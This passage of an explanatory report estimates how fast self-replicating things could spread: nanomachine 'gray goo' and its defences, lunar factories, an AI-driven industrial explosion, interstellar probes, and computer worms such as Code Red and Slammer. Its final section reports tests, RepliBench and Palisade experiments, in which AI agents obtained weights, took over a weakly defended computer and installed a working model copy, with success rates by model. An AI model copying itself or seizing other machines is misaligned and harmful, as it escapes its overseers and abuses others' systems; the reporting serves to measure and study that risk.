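Freitas concluded that every scenario in the paper could be detected early and that defences could follow quickly. The paper recommends continuous infrared surveillance by satellite to find unexplained hot spots, and direct sampling of land, sea and air as the technology develops. It also calls for research into countermeasures and an immediate international moratorium on building replicators that forage on their own, though computer simulations could continue.

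The most ambitious proposal is a standing population of microscopic inspectors. Visiting every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year, at 100 seconds a visit, would take about 10<sup>21</sup> inspectors. They would have a total volume of 1,000 cubic metres, use 10 gigawatts and not need to replicate. Freitas argued that they would have the advantage over an invader, because destroying a complicated machine takes less energy than building one, and an invader has to copy and defend itself at the same time.

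Finney objected that detecting an invasion does not stop it. A system that can enter and inspect every cell would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, yet Freitas assumes it would face invaders less efficient than grass. If the invaders came first, the inspection system would not yet exist. McCluskey made the same point about detection, citing AIDS, wildfires and military invasions, which can all do great damage after people notice them. Freitas and Merkle report that the computer scientist Bill Joy thought such a shield too dangerous to deploy.

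Bradbury replied that defences would develop alongside the threat, starting with existing heat sensors. Weapons could be crude, because diamond burns in air at 870 to 1,070 kelvin and a propane torch could destroy the machines. If defences were ready, deploying them would take days or weeks, so seven months' warning would be nearly as useful as 20. Bradbury conceded that without preparation even 20 months would make little difference. Freitas and Merkle likewise wrote in 2004 that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

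Defence depends on the response window, the time between when a growing population can be detected and when it can no longer be removed. Bradbury expected early detection because existing sensors could find very small hot spots, and with enough monitoring people would know the day anyone released the machines. That may hold for a single outbreak, but Finney replied with an attack that would leave almost no response window. An attacker spreads billions of dormant seeds around the world over many months, and they all start copying at once. No single spot is hot enough to stand out. By the time the machines' combined heat is enough to warm the planet by 4 °C, they have consumed about a millionth of the biosphere. Finney calculated that six or seven more doublings, or about ten minutes, would raise their heat output to the level that boils water at the surface. With less rounding, the figure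 is five doublings. The air and ground would take longer to heat up, but a neutron beam or a torch is little use against billions of sites. Finney's case depends on satellites missing the individual hot spots while they are still small.

One scenario in the paper, "gray dust", would leave little time to respond. The dust would consist of airborne machines that run on sunlight and take their carbon from carbon dioxide. Freitas calculates that one such machine, copying itself every 2,750 seconds, could have enough descendants to shade the whole Earth in two days. Instruments that measure sunlight would detect a 1% dimming only three and a half hours before the shading was complete. Dust monitors of the kind used in microchip factories might detect the machines when there were a hundred-millionth as many, provided they could distinguish them from ordinary dust, which would extend the warning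 to about 14 hours.

Freitas proposes a fleet of defensive machines carrying extremely fine nets, launched in 88-kilogram loads from a million sites. One sweep of the atmosphere would take about 24 hours, longer than either warning period. The dust machines would have darkened the sky by then, but the defensive machines could still catch up. The dust machines would be shading one another, so their growth would no longer be exponential, and they would need another 72 days to use up the remaining carbon.

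The time may be even shorter than three and a half hours. Freitas assumes that a single chemical bond broken by ultraviolet light disables a machine, so he gives each one a thick graphite shield, which makes it larger and slower to copy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced technology, objected that this assumption is cautious when arguing that a machine could work, but incautious when estimating how fast the fastest possible machine could be. A design that tolerated more damage could be smaller and copy itself faster.

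### Could anyone build such a machine?

Every living cell is a microscopic replicator that works at ordinary temperatures, so the dispute is about whether engineers could make something that replicates better than cells do. Freitas and Merkle quote an analysis by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a research group, which says that gray goo would have to move around, protect itself with a shell, store and read its own blueprints, break down whatever chemicals it meets, and turn the results into new machinery, all within one tiny device. The group thought this combination could not arise by accident, though someone might eventually build it on purpose. In *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, the charity evaluator GiveWell agrees that the machines would need deliberate design, and is highly uncertain whether they are possible.

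In an exchange with Drexler, the chemist Richard Smalley argued that a mechanical arm cannot simply push atoms into place, because guiding a reaction takes a large, jointed group of surrounding atoms, much like an enzyme. Drexler's supporters replied that Smalley had attacked a design Drexler never proposed. If Smalley was right, workable machines would have to resemble living cells more closely and might share their weaknesses.

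Freitas later raised a more specific doubt in *A Proposal to Evaluate the Possibility of "Thermal Censorship" of the Existential Ecophagic Risk*, which reports that simulated reactions for building diamond atom by atom appear extremely reliable at about 80 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. At room temperature, several important steps may have competing reactions that put atoms in the wrong place. A desktop factory could refrigerate its workspace and check for errors, but a microscopic machine in a forest has no room for the equipment to do either.

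Replicators would have to assemble their copies very precisely. Suppose that a copy takes 70 million placements and any mistake ruins it. With one error per hundred million placements, about half of all copies work. With one per million, the chance of a working copy is about 4 in 10<sup>31</sup>, and the population never gets started. Real machines might tolerate some misplaced atoms, so these figures show how sharp the threshold could be, but not where it is. Freitas proposed a study of whether room-temperature assembly could be reliable enough.

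To live on air alone, gray dust would also have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Freitas considered this very difficult but theoretically possible. Finney, who was otherwise the more worried of the two, found it questionable because most larger designs also need heavier elements.

A replicator that consumes fewer kinds of material might be easier to build. Freitas thought the greatest near-term risk could come from simple replicators that consume one uniform, energy-rich material, such as the asphalt in roads or the rubber in tyres. The world's road asphalt weighs about 0.6% as much as the biosphere. These replicators could do great damage without threatening all life, and traffic would carry them from place to place.

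### Which assumptions determine the timeline

The table starts with Freitas's seven-month case and changes one assumption at a time. Each figure covers the heat-limited phase, from when waste heat starts to slow the machines until they finish.

| Assumption | Duration |
|---|---|
| Freitas's faster case (100 MJ/kg, surface at 27 °C) | 7 months |
| Machines keep warming to 4 °C | 39 months |
| Machines let the surface reach 100 °C | 1 month |
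| Only the mass of new machines counts towards the heat | 4 weeks |
| Machines release 10 MJ/kg, as Finney suggested | 3 weeks |
| Machines convert a tenth of what they kill, as McCluskey suggested | 3 weeks |

The duration is the heat released divided by the permitted power, so when the changes are combined, their effects multiply. The last three together would reduce seven months to about seven hours. The correction to the energy total follows from Freitas's own definitions, so four weeks is a better starting point than seven months. The other two changes depend on what a designer could achieve.

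The replication time largely determines the result of the two-hour calculation, but it hardly affects these figures. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 seconds delays the start of the heat-limited phase by less than a day and barely changes the phase's length. The replication time is decisive for gray dust, because going from a 1% dimming to full shade always takes about 4.6 replication times.

All these durations assume a machine that can digest every kind of living matter and copy itself accurately outdoors at ambient temperature. If Freitas is right to doubt that assembly can work at room temperature, diamond-based machines could not copy themselves outdoors even once.

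## How quickly could robots, factories and space probes multiply?

Larger machines would not have to assemble copies atom by atom, which may not be possible, because they could smelt, cast and bolt metal together as industry already does. But they would multiply much more slowly. Published estimates of the time such a system would need to copy itself range from 90 days to about a thousand years. Much of the spread comes from different assumptions about what counts as a copy and which parts the system can import.

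### Factories on the Moon

In NASA's 1980 study, a 100-ton seed factory on the Moon would use local materials to build a second factory within a year. *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), the part of the study's report on the factory, describes a system that people could reprogram and control remotely. To prove that the factory could make all its own parts, engineers would need a complete parts list and evidence that it could make enough of each part within the year. The study team argued that the factory could plausibly do this but did not demonstrate it.

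The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* describes a workshop group that estimated a replication time of 90 days for a 37-ton installation. In that time, a six-ton chemical plant would produce 8 tons of aluminium, 3 of iron, 12 of silicon and 24 of oxygen. A machine shop would turn the solids into another chemical plant, another machine shop and another mass driver (an electromagnetic launcher). The metals and silicon total only 23 tons, so 90 days of output would not be enough to copy the entire 37-ton installation.

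*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting with 7.7 tonnes of equipment on the Moon, too little to copy itself. It would include excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, 3D printers and three humanoid robots operated by people on Earth. These machines would make a cruder set from poor alloys, which would weigh 2.5 times as much for the same work. That set would make a better one, and so on through six generations of about two years each. Earth would supply the electronics at first, but machines on the Moon would make 90% of them by the third generation and all of them by the sixth.

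In the fastest version of the model, people launch 41 tonnes in total and end up with 40,000 tonnes of industry and as many as 100,000 robots. If the machines manufacture at half that rate, people launch 12 tonnes and end up with 156 tonnes of industry and 60 robots. Halving the speed makes the final industry about 250 times smaller, although the slower version is only about eight years behind. Having solar power 40% of the time instead of 70% reduces the final industry more than tenfold, because each generation's shortfall carries over into the next. The 1.75-fold difference in power compounds to about 16-fold over five generations.

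Replication time depends largely on printing speed. Metzger and colleagues assume that each printer deposits half a kilogram an hour, but commercial machines at the time managed 0.10 to 0.15. At that rate, each generation could take as long as ten years. Adding printers helps only up to a point, because each one adds to the mass that must be copied. A 300-kilogram printer that deposits 0.1 kilograms an hour for 70% of the time needs six months to print its own weight, and 15 months to print a crude version 2.5 times as heavy. Metzger and colleagues give three months and seven and a half, which fit their smaller, 169-kilogram printer. They suggest printing moulds and casting most parts in them, which should be much faster.

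### An automated economy on Earth

On Earth, self-replication could start from existing industry. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) considers what would happen if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, also ran robots that did the physical work. Mines, steelworks, chip plants and robot factories would together build more of each.

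Binder's calculation uses United States government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. It applies a method of von Neumann's for finding the fastest rate, g, at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything:

x = Ax + Wx + gCx

Here x is the yearly output of every industry, A is the goods each industry uses up, W is the replacements for worn-out equipment, and C is the stock of equipment needed for each unit of yearly output. For a single industry this becomes g = (1 − a − w)/c. Suppose an industry uses up 40% of its output as inputs and another 10% to replace equipment. If it needs equipment worth half a year's output, g is 1 per year and the industry doubles in about eight months. If it needs a full year's worth, doubling takes nearly 17 months.

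In Binder's more technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the growth rate g for the whole economy is 0.85 per year if labour is free and plants run around the clock except for realistic downtime. Paying for the robots and computers that replace workers lowers it only to 0.79. Adding more expensive mining and energy brings it to 0.70, and adding construction delays brings it to 0.59, a doubling time of 1.2 years. People would surely consume part of the output, which raises the doubling time to 2.2 years in Binder's illustration.

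Robots in the model cost little compared with the labour they replace. A $30,000 robot that works day and night in place of people paid $30 an hour does about $260,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. The present economy could not use many more factories because it lacks the workers to staff them, and it consumes about four-fifths of its output. An automated economy could put far more of its output into growth.

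These rates apply to an economy that already has many steelworks and machine-tool plants. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services for such growth, and hardly any capable robots. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

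*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar of the research group Forethought, also estimates a doubling time of about a year, but predicts that growth would accelerate. It estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If the growth rate doubles after every five doublings in number, a thousandfold increase takes seven and a half years instead of ten. If it doubles after every doubling in number, the same increase takes two years. The date of a thousandfold increase depends heavily on how fast robots improve, which nobody has yet been able to measure for robots that build robots.

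A note accompanying a repost of Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objects that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but does little to establish how likely it is. The objection seems right, because the tables show how much steel and machinery a new factory needs, but the calculation assumes full automation.

### Probes between the stars

*A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) describes a vessel called REPRO that weighs 10.7 million tonnes, about 94% of it fusion fuel. It would take about 50 years to reach the nearby Barnard's star, where it would land a 443-tonne seed on a moon of a giant planet. The seed would spend 500 years growing into a factory about 780 times its own mass, which would then build a new probe in another 500 years. If the seed started on the probe immediately, it would need 390,000 years.

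Those figures imply that the factory doubles in size about every 52 years, and that a faster schedule than Freitas's is possible. If the factory grew for 640 years before starting on the probe, it could finish the probe in another 75, so the first copy would be ready after about 715 years instead of 1,000. Freitas estimates that a factory left to grow for 1,000 years could build three probes every two years.

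The physicist Frank Tipler made such probes famous by using them to argue that there are no other intelligent species in the Galaxy. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, recounts his argument that any species attempting interstellar communication would eventually develop a machine able to build anything, including itself. Sending such machines would be the cheapest way to explore. According to *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI* (Ellery, 2024), they would have reached the Solar System within about a million years, a tiny fraction of the Galaxy's age. Because nobody has found one, Tipler concluded that none had been sent.

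Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that civilisations might refrain from building such probes because of the danger. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, objects that this would have to hold for every civilisation, since one launch is enough. This is a good objection to any explanation based only on motives. However, Ellery concedes that nobody has mapped the Solar System finely enough to rule out probes, and Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, considers what to look for and where. Our failure to find probes so far is therefore weak evidence about how fast real ones would spread.

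In Ellery's 2022 model, each probe makes two copies per generation and keeps working, so the population triples. Ellery adds up 3 + 3<sup>2</sup> + … + 3<sup>24</sup> and gets 424 billion probes after 24 generations, enough for the whole Galaxy. But this sum counts surviving probes again in every generation. The final population is 3<sup>24</sup>, or 282 billion.

Distance is a bigger problem with the figure of 24 generations. Ellery assumes that a probe travels for about a century at a tenth of the speed of light on each journey, covering 10 light-years. After 24 such journeys, the probes are at most 240 light-years from home, in a region with about 230,000 stars. Ellery therefore bases the total time on the width of the Galaxy, 100,000 light-years, which a probe at that speed would cross in a million years.

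Crossing the Galaxy in steps of 10 light-years takes 10,000 journeys. If the probes stop for five years each time to copy themselves, the stops add only 50,000 years. Freitas's 1,000-year stops add 10 million years, which agrees with his own rough figure for exploring the Galaxy. Slower engines would add more time than either kind of stop. *Prospect of von Neumann probes and the implications for the Sagan-Tipler debate* (2022) mentions nuclear engines and sails that would need around 1,000 years per light-year, so the travel alone would take 100 million years.

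### The timelines side by side

| Proposal | Seed | Time to copy or double | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI workshop | 37 tons | 90 days | Only the main machines need copying |
| NASA lunar factory | 100 tons | 1 year | The Moon can supply every part |
| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tonnes, with later launches | 2-year generations | Printers become faster and the Moon eventually makes chips |
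| *The Industrial Explosion* | Existing industry | About 1 year, then faster | Robots replace workers and keep improving |
| Binder | Existing industry, shifted towards machinery | 1 to 2 years | AGI replaces all labour in production |
| Freitas | 443 tonnes | 1,000 years, plus travel | Fusion engines work and the factory makes everything |
| Tipler | One probe | About a million years to reach the Solar System | Any advanced civilisation would launch one |
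| Sagan and Newman | None | No growth | Civilisations would judge probes too dangerous |
| Ellery | One probe | A few years at most, plus about a century of travel | 3D printers can make motors and electronics from asteroids |

A system's closure is the share of its needs that it can meet without outside help. All the proposals in which a population grows require high closure, though the SSI workshop's proposal requires it only for the main machines, and Metzger and colleagues' proposal does not require it at the start.

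### How closed is industry today?

In a January 2026 essay, *What (and how far off) is self-replicating capital?*, Trammell offers a way to measure how much human work a product still needs. Suppose a robot costs $100. Its maker keeps $20 as profit, pays $30 in wages and spends $50 on parts. The parts maker, which for simplicity buys nothing, splits its $50 equally between profit and wages. In total, owners of capital receive $45 and workers receive $55, so the capital share is 45%. If that share reached 100%, no one would need to work anywhere in the supply chain.

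Real supply chains contain loops, because steelmakers buy machines and machine makers buy steel. Trammell deals with these by tracing a dollar back through every round of purchases. If v stands for a dollar spent on robots and A is again the table of what industries buy from one another, total spending along the chain is

v + Av + A<sup>2</sup>v + A<sup>3</sup>v + … = (I − A)<sup>−1</sup>v

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying each industry's part of this total by its profit share and its wage share gives the amounts that go to capital and labour. Trammell divides the capital amount by the sum of the two, which leaves out taxes.

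The official tables have no separate category for robots. The figure for US computers and electronics is about 40%, roughly the same as for the whole economy, with no trend over decades of data ending in 2023. Trammell asks readers to double-check the numbers before relying on them.

The measure is based on money, so it may not reflect what production physically requires. Crude oil usually has the highest share of any product because much of its price goes to whoever owns the oil field, but oil wells still need crews. Large profits at a chip company would also raise the share without any added automation. If the only worker were a technician who earned $1 of every $10,000, the share would be 99.99%, even if production would stop without that technician.

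The flat line shows that decades of ordinary automation had not been closing the gap, so anyone who expects robots to build robots without people is predicting a break from that record. It does not rule out Binder's scenario, which begins with an AI that did not exist in 2023 and that could replace many kinds of worker at once.

### Why the last missing part can set the pace

Suppose a robot factory makes 99% of each robot by weight and buys the remaining 1%, the chips. There are 1,000 robots, and their number doubles every year. Outside suppliers can provide chips for a million robots a year.

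The chip supply doesn't limit growth for the first ten years. By then there are about a million robots, and building another million in the following year uses that year's entire chip supply. After that, the factories can add only a million robots a year, however much steel and labour they have. After 20 years there are 11 million robots instead of a billion. If each robot needed only a tenth as many chips, growth would reach the limit only 3.3 years later. If the chip supply grew by 20% a year, growth would reach the limit in the fourteenth year, and robot production would then double only every 3.8 years.

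Metzger and colleagues found the same pattern for the Moon. Importing a few light chips makes it much cheaper to start, but within a few decades the chips alone become too expensive to launch. Their plan therefore ends with lithography machines on the Moon, which print circuits onto silicon.

Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued with Binder over whether chips would hold back growth on Earth. One suggested that doubling production of the most advanced chips every year would be hard even with unlimited money, because the industry is complex and its equipment takes a long time to deliver. Binder replied that chips account for a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long delivery times. But he accepted that a bottleneck might be hidden within a broader category in his tables.

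The reader has the stronger argument about the early years. In the example above, a shortage of chips would stop the doubling even if chips made up only 1% of the robot's cost as well as 1% of its weight. Cheap chips make it more affordable to expand production, but the expansion still takes time. Binder's figures describe an economy that has already built enough chip plants. Another reader pointed out that older, larger kinds of chip would be much easier to mass-produce, which would help if they were good enough for robots.

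Making chips is a problem for probes too. Ellery reports 3D-printing electric motors and describes a way to print the circuits of a neural network, but that design is still far from a probe that makes its own computers out of an asteroid. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *Probing the Galaxy* (2022) identifies chip manufacture as a process that is hard to shrink. Being unable to make chips would be a serious problem for a probe, since no supplier could send it any.

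### What exists now

In 2026, the Chinese companies XPeng and UBTech have production lines for humanoid robots. A robot that helps assemble others on such a line does one of the last steps in making a robot. According to Binder, a robot is made of metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors, much like a car. The metal and chips come from outside suppliers, who employ people at their mines, furnaces and chip plants. If deliveries stopped, the robots on the line could not build a complete copy of themselves from ore.

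Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, proposes a number for how much of the work such a system does:

degree of self-replication = complexity of the whole system / complexity of its most complex input part

Complexity can be measured simply by counting parts. If a robot with 5,000 parts assembles copies of itself from modules, and the most complex module has 500 parts, the degree is 5,000 divided by 500, or 10. Chirikjian estimates a degree in the tens or hundreds for the self-replicating robots built so far, and perhaps in the millions for a bacterium, which assembles itself from small molecules. Even one chip among the inputs keeps the degree low, because so much manufacturing has already gone into it. Chirikjian sees some advantage in this, since a system that cannot make its own computers or lasers cannot run out of control for generations.

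Xenobots, small clusters of living frog cells, are the closest thing to a physical replicator in the laboratory. In experiments reported in 2021, they swam around a dish and pushed loose cells into heaps, and some of the heaps grew into new clusters that could do the same. The copying continues only while experimenters supply more loose cells, because xenobots cannot make their own building material.

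### What could make growth faster

Binder's doubling time of about a year assumes that robots use 2017 production methods designed for human workers. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* drops that assumption and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months, using only methods already used somewhere in industry. Robots do not need offices or payroll departments. Replacing a worker with robots and computers would also cost only about 8% of today's wage, so robots could use older methods that needed more workers but less machinery, and in some industries the best method in the model dates from 1947.

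Cheaper machines that wear out sooner would also speed up growth. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years is a negligible part of a much larger stock for nearly all its life. It would be better to build less durable machines and use the savings to build more of them.

Experience would presumably lower costs further. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* wrote that, historically, halving the cost of most hardware has taken one to 2.5 doublings of production, and far fewer for computer chips. A reader of Binder's series suggested making everything smaller, because most industrial processes run five times faster at a fifth of the size, and arrived at a doubling time of five weeks. The same reader pointed out that ovens and electric motors do not scale this way. The tiny factories would also eventually have to build full-sized ones.

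Energy sets a more definite limit. A power source cannot multiply faster than it can produce the energy needed to build another like it. With present methods, an electricity supply based on solar panels takes about 1.6 years to produce that much energy, which caps its growth rate at about 0.64 per year. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected to its shortest doubling times on these grounds. In response to the same problem, the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a stripped-down solar power system with thin panels that last a single year. It could produce the energy needed to replace itself in about ten days, even with storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines included. Counting the factories that make it and the time they take to build, it could double in 16 days. The design relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale, and Binder thinks that robots, vehicles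 and chips may limit growth more tightly than energy does.

### What could make growth slower

Mining takes more equipment as miners use up the best deposits. In Binder's model, doubling the equipment needed for all mining and drilling lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70 per year, and a tenfold increase lowers it to 0.32. Most of the slowdown comes from oil and gas, because metals are a small part of the economy's costs. Building four times today's stock of capital would use up most of the world's remaining oil.

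An economy that switched to solar power and batteries would grow at 0.45 per year, doubling about every year and a half. Even this is probably too fast for present technology. The model includes only four hours of battery storage, and Binder agreed with a reader that this is not enough to make solar power reliable.

Permits and construction delays have a larger effect as growth speeds up. Suppose that equipment produces new equipment at a rate a, but each new piece has to wait for a time τ before it can start work. The growth rate then satisfies

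g = ae<sup>−gτ</sup>

If *a* is 0.8 per year and the wait is six months, the economy doubles every 1.2 years. If each new piece of equipment also needed a permit that took two years, the doubling time would be 2.0 years. Making the equipment twice as productive would then shorten the doubling time only to 1.4 years, compared with about 0.7 years without the permits.

Binder's shorter delays exclude the time needed for permits, assuming that AGI would eliminate regulatory delays. They also assume construction at least as fast as the fastest on record. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Robots might solve the engineering problem of building faster, but permits depend on officials, courts and neighbours, who may have reasons to move slowly.

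Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but not stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than those that did not. That argument is strongest for a country that can make every essential part. A country that allowed the robots but had no chip plants would have to import chips until it built its own, so its first doublings would depend on what other countries were willing to sell.

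## How fast has self-replicating software spread?

Software can multiply much faster than factories because it spreads to computers that people have already built. Computer worms have done this many times, and researchers measured two of the largest outbreaks as they happened. Their data let us compare a growth equation with a real population of replicators. AI agents can now copy themselves too, but the evidence about them comes from small test networks.

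### The Morris worm

Some early worms were meant to be useful. In 1982 John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto wrote five that did harmless jobs such as posting announcements. Moore, Shannon and Brown recount in *Code-Red* (2002) that researchers gave up on worms as tools after realising how much damage a faulty one could do.

At 18:00 on 2 November 1988, Robert Morris released a 99-line worm onto the Internet. Six and a half hours later, Andy Sudduth of Harvard University posted a warning that a virus might be on the loose. Computers across the United States were slowing to a halt as the worm used up their processing power. A participant in a 2001 mailing-list thread, *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?*, estimated that Morris's worm infected about 10% of the computers then on the Internet. Administrators ended the outbreak over the next few days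 by disconnecting computers and installing fixes. Because there is no hourly record of the number of copies, the worm's doubling time can't be estimated reliably.

### Code Red

Much better data exist for Code Red, which spread in July 2001. Moore and colleagues were monitoring a block of unused addresses that made up 1/256 of the Internet's address space. Ordinary traffic rarely goes to unused addresses, so a computer that repeatedly contacted them was probably infected and searching for others to infect.

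The first version of the worm appeared on 12 July and spread slowly. Every copy tried the same list of addresses in the same order, so new copies mostly contacted computers that earlier copies had already tried. A version that appeared on 19 July chose addresses at random. It was otherwise identical but infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. A forecast based on the first week's growth would have been far too low.

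Random searching leads to a simple growth equation. Suppose each copy tries s addresses a second out of A possible addresses, and V of those addresses belong to vulnerable computers. When N computers are already infected, the chance that a try reaches a new victim is (V − N)/A. The infected population therefore grows at the rate

dN/dt = sN(V − N)/A = rN(1 − N/V), where r = sV/A

This is the logistic equation, with the number of vulnerable computers as its upper limit. The Internet at the time had about 4.3 billion possible addresses.

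Moore and colleagues compared their counts with a logistic curve that had a ceiling of 360,000, a growth rate of 1.6 per hour and a halfway point at 16:00, and the two matched reasonably well. At its steepest, the curve adds 2,400 computers a minute, while the highest rate the monitors recorded was about 2,000 a minute.

The curve fits less well near the top. It reaches 99% of its ceiling by 19:00, leaving few computers to infect, but the worm was still infecting new ones at midnight. The copies then stopped spreading because the author had programmed them to stop on the 20th of each month. By then, administrators had also repaired or disconnected some of the infected computers. The apparent ceiling of 360,000 therefore depended partly on the date and on what people did, and the equation includes neither.

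### A successful forecast

The same program started spreading again on 1 August. The day before, a participant in the mailing-list thread predicted that it would infect 100,000 to 300,000 computers within a few hours. Monitors counted about 275,000 by the end of 1 August, so the predicted size was right, but the program took longer to spread than predicted. The forecaster could estimate from the July outbreak roughly how many computers were vulnerable, an advantage few others would have.

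The August outbreak also spread much more slowly than the July one. In the logistic equation, growth is fastest at half the ceiling, where it equals rV/4. Since r is proportional to V, the peak is proportional to V<sup>2</sup>, so a 23% smaller outbreak should have a peak about 41% lower. The actual peak fell by about three-quarters, from roughly 120,000 new infections an hour to 30,000. Some Internet providers had started blocking the worm's traffic, which may explain part of the difference.

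Computer owners were slow to install the fix, which Microsoft had published 23 days before the July outbreak. In the last week of July, despite heavy news coverage, the share of previously infected computers with the fix rose by only about 1.5% a day. After the worm returned, that share doubled from 32% to 64%. By 14 August, 66% of previously infected computers in the United Kingdom had the fix, compared with 13% in China.

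Counting the copies was difficult. Between 2 and 16 August, monitors recorded infected computers at two million addresses, but no more than 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period. Many Internet providers gave a computer a new address each time it connected, so the same computer could be counted many times. Other computers shared a single address, which hid some infections. Moore and colleagues concluded that the number of addresses was not an accurate measure of the number of infected computers over periods longer than a day.

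### Slammer

The Slammer worm began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes and at least 75,000 computers in total, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003).

Slammer spread faster than Code Red mainly because its copies did not wait for replies. A copy of Code Red tried about 11 addresses a second because it spent most of its time waiting for replies. Slammer was only 376 bytes long, and each copy could send itself out as fast as its Internet connection allowed. Early on, the average copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second.

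Growth at first followed the logistic curve very closely, then levelled off abruptly. The total peaked at about 55 million tries a second after just under three minutes, compared with the 300 million that 75,000 copies would have made at 4,000 each. It fell short because the copies had filled the available network connections and were competing with one another. Some networks shut down under the load. In the equation s is constant, but here it fell as the population grew.

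This crowding makes it hard to say exactly how long the outbreak took. With the published doubling time of 8.5 seconds, the logistic equation predicts that the worm would spread from one computer to 90% of 75,000 in less than three minutes. The measurements establish only that it did so within ten minutes. The most accurate monitor temporarily stopped recording after 2 minutes and 40 seconds, at about the time growth stopped following the curve. Researchers had also lost data on Code Red, when a filter against the worm cut off their main data source half an hour after the curve's halfway point.

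Slammer was unusually easy to block because it used a channel that few essential services needed, and many sites were blocking its traffic within an hour. By then, it had infected almost every vulnerable computer, although a fix had been available for six months. The blocking relieved the congestion but did not reduce the number of infections.

Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, but the congestion it caused led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines and interfered with elections. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), a journal article by the same team, adds that Slammer disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Predicting these effects would have required knowing which services depended on the same networks, even with a perfect forecast of the number of copies.

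### Doubling times and ceilings

The published doubling times for the Code Red and Slammer worms are probably too long. The Slammer report by Moore and colleagues gives 37 minutes for Code Red and 8.5 seconds for Slammer. It also gives an initial infection rate of about seven computers a minute for each copy of Slammer, or one every 8.6 seconds. When copies are made at random moments, a population with that average replication time doubles about every six seconds. The Code Red figure seems to have the same problem, since at a growth rate of 1.6 per hour each copy makes a new infection every 37.5 minutes on average, but the number of copies doubles every 26 minutes.

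Some evidence suggests that Slammer spread more slowly. With 4,000 tries a second and 75,000 vulnerable computers, r = sV/A gives a doubling time of about ten seconds. But 75,000 is a minimum, and a higher number would shorten the doubling time. A doubling time between six and ten seconds fits the evidence.

The formula for r is also useful for forecasting. Early counts usually reveal little about where growth will stop, but with a worm that searches at random, the number of vulnerable computers determines both the growth rate and the ceiling. Anyone who knows how fast the population is growing and how often each copy tries an address can calculate

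V = rA/s

For Code Red this gives 174,000 vulnerable computers, about half the number that the worm infected. The estimate may be too low because some of the 11 tries a second were repeat tries at addresses that had not answered. For Slammer the same method gives 125,000, compared with a count of at least 75,000 that certainly missed some. These errors are small for an estimate that someone could make while nearly all the vulnerable computers were still uninfected.

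This method would fail for a worm that did not search evenly. CodeRedII, which was unrelated to the original Code Red, appeared on 4 August 2001 and mostly tried addresses close to the computer it was on. Each copy also waited a day before it began to spread. The researchers' monitors showed no visible change in traffic when CodeRedII appeared, although another group later estimated that it produced three times as many probes as Code Red.

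### Can AI models copy themselves?

An AI model has much more to copy than a worm does. It has to transfer its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. It also needs a harness, the program through which it operates a computer, and software to run the weights. One model in the tests below has 119 gigabytes of weights, about 300 million times the size of Slammer.

Early tests examined the necessary skills separately. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute introduced RepliBench, a set of tasks covering four abilities: obtaining computing resources, obtaining a model's weights, setting up a copy and keeping it running. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that, when given ten attempts and needing only one to work, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more than half the time on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. A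 model with a 7% chance of success per attempt would meet that standard. RepliBench also never required a model to do everything in a single run, which is harder because every step has to work. A ten-step job whose steps each work 90% of the time succeeds only 35% of the time.

Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade combined the steps in more than 1,000 experiments. They instructed an agent on one computer to take control of a second, weakly defended computer and install a working model there. A run succeeded if the installed model answered requests.

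| Model running the attempt | Model it installed | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
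| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |

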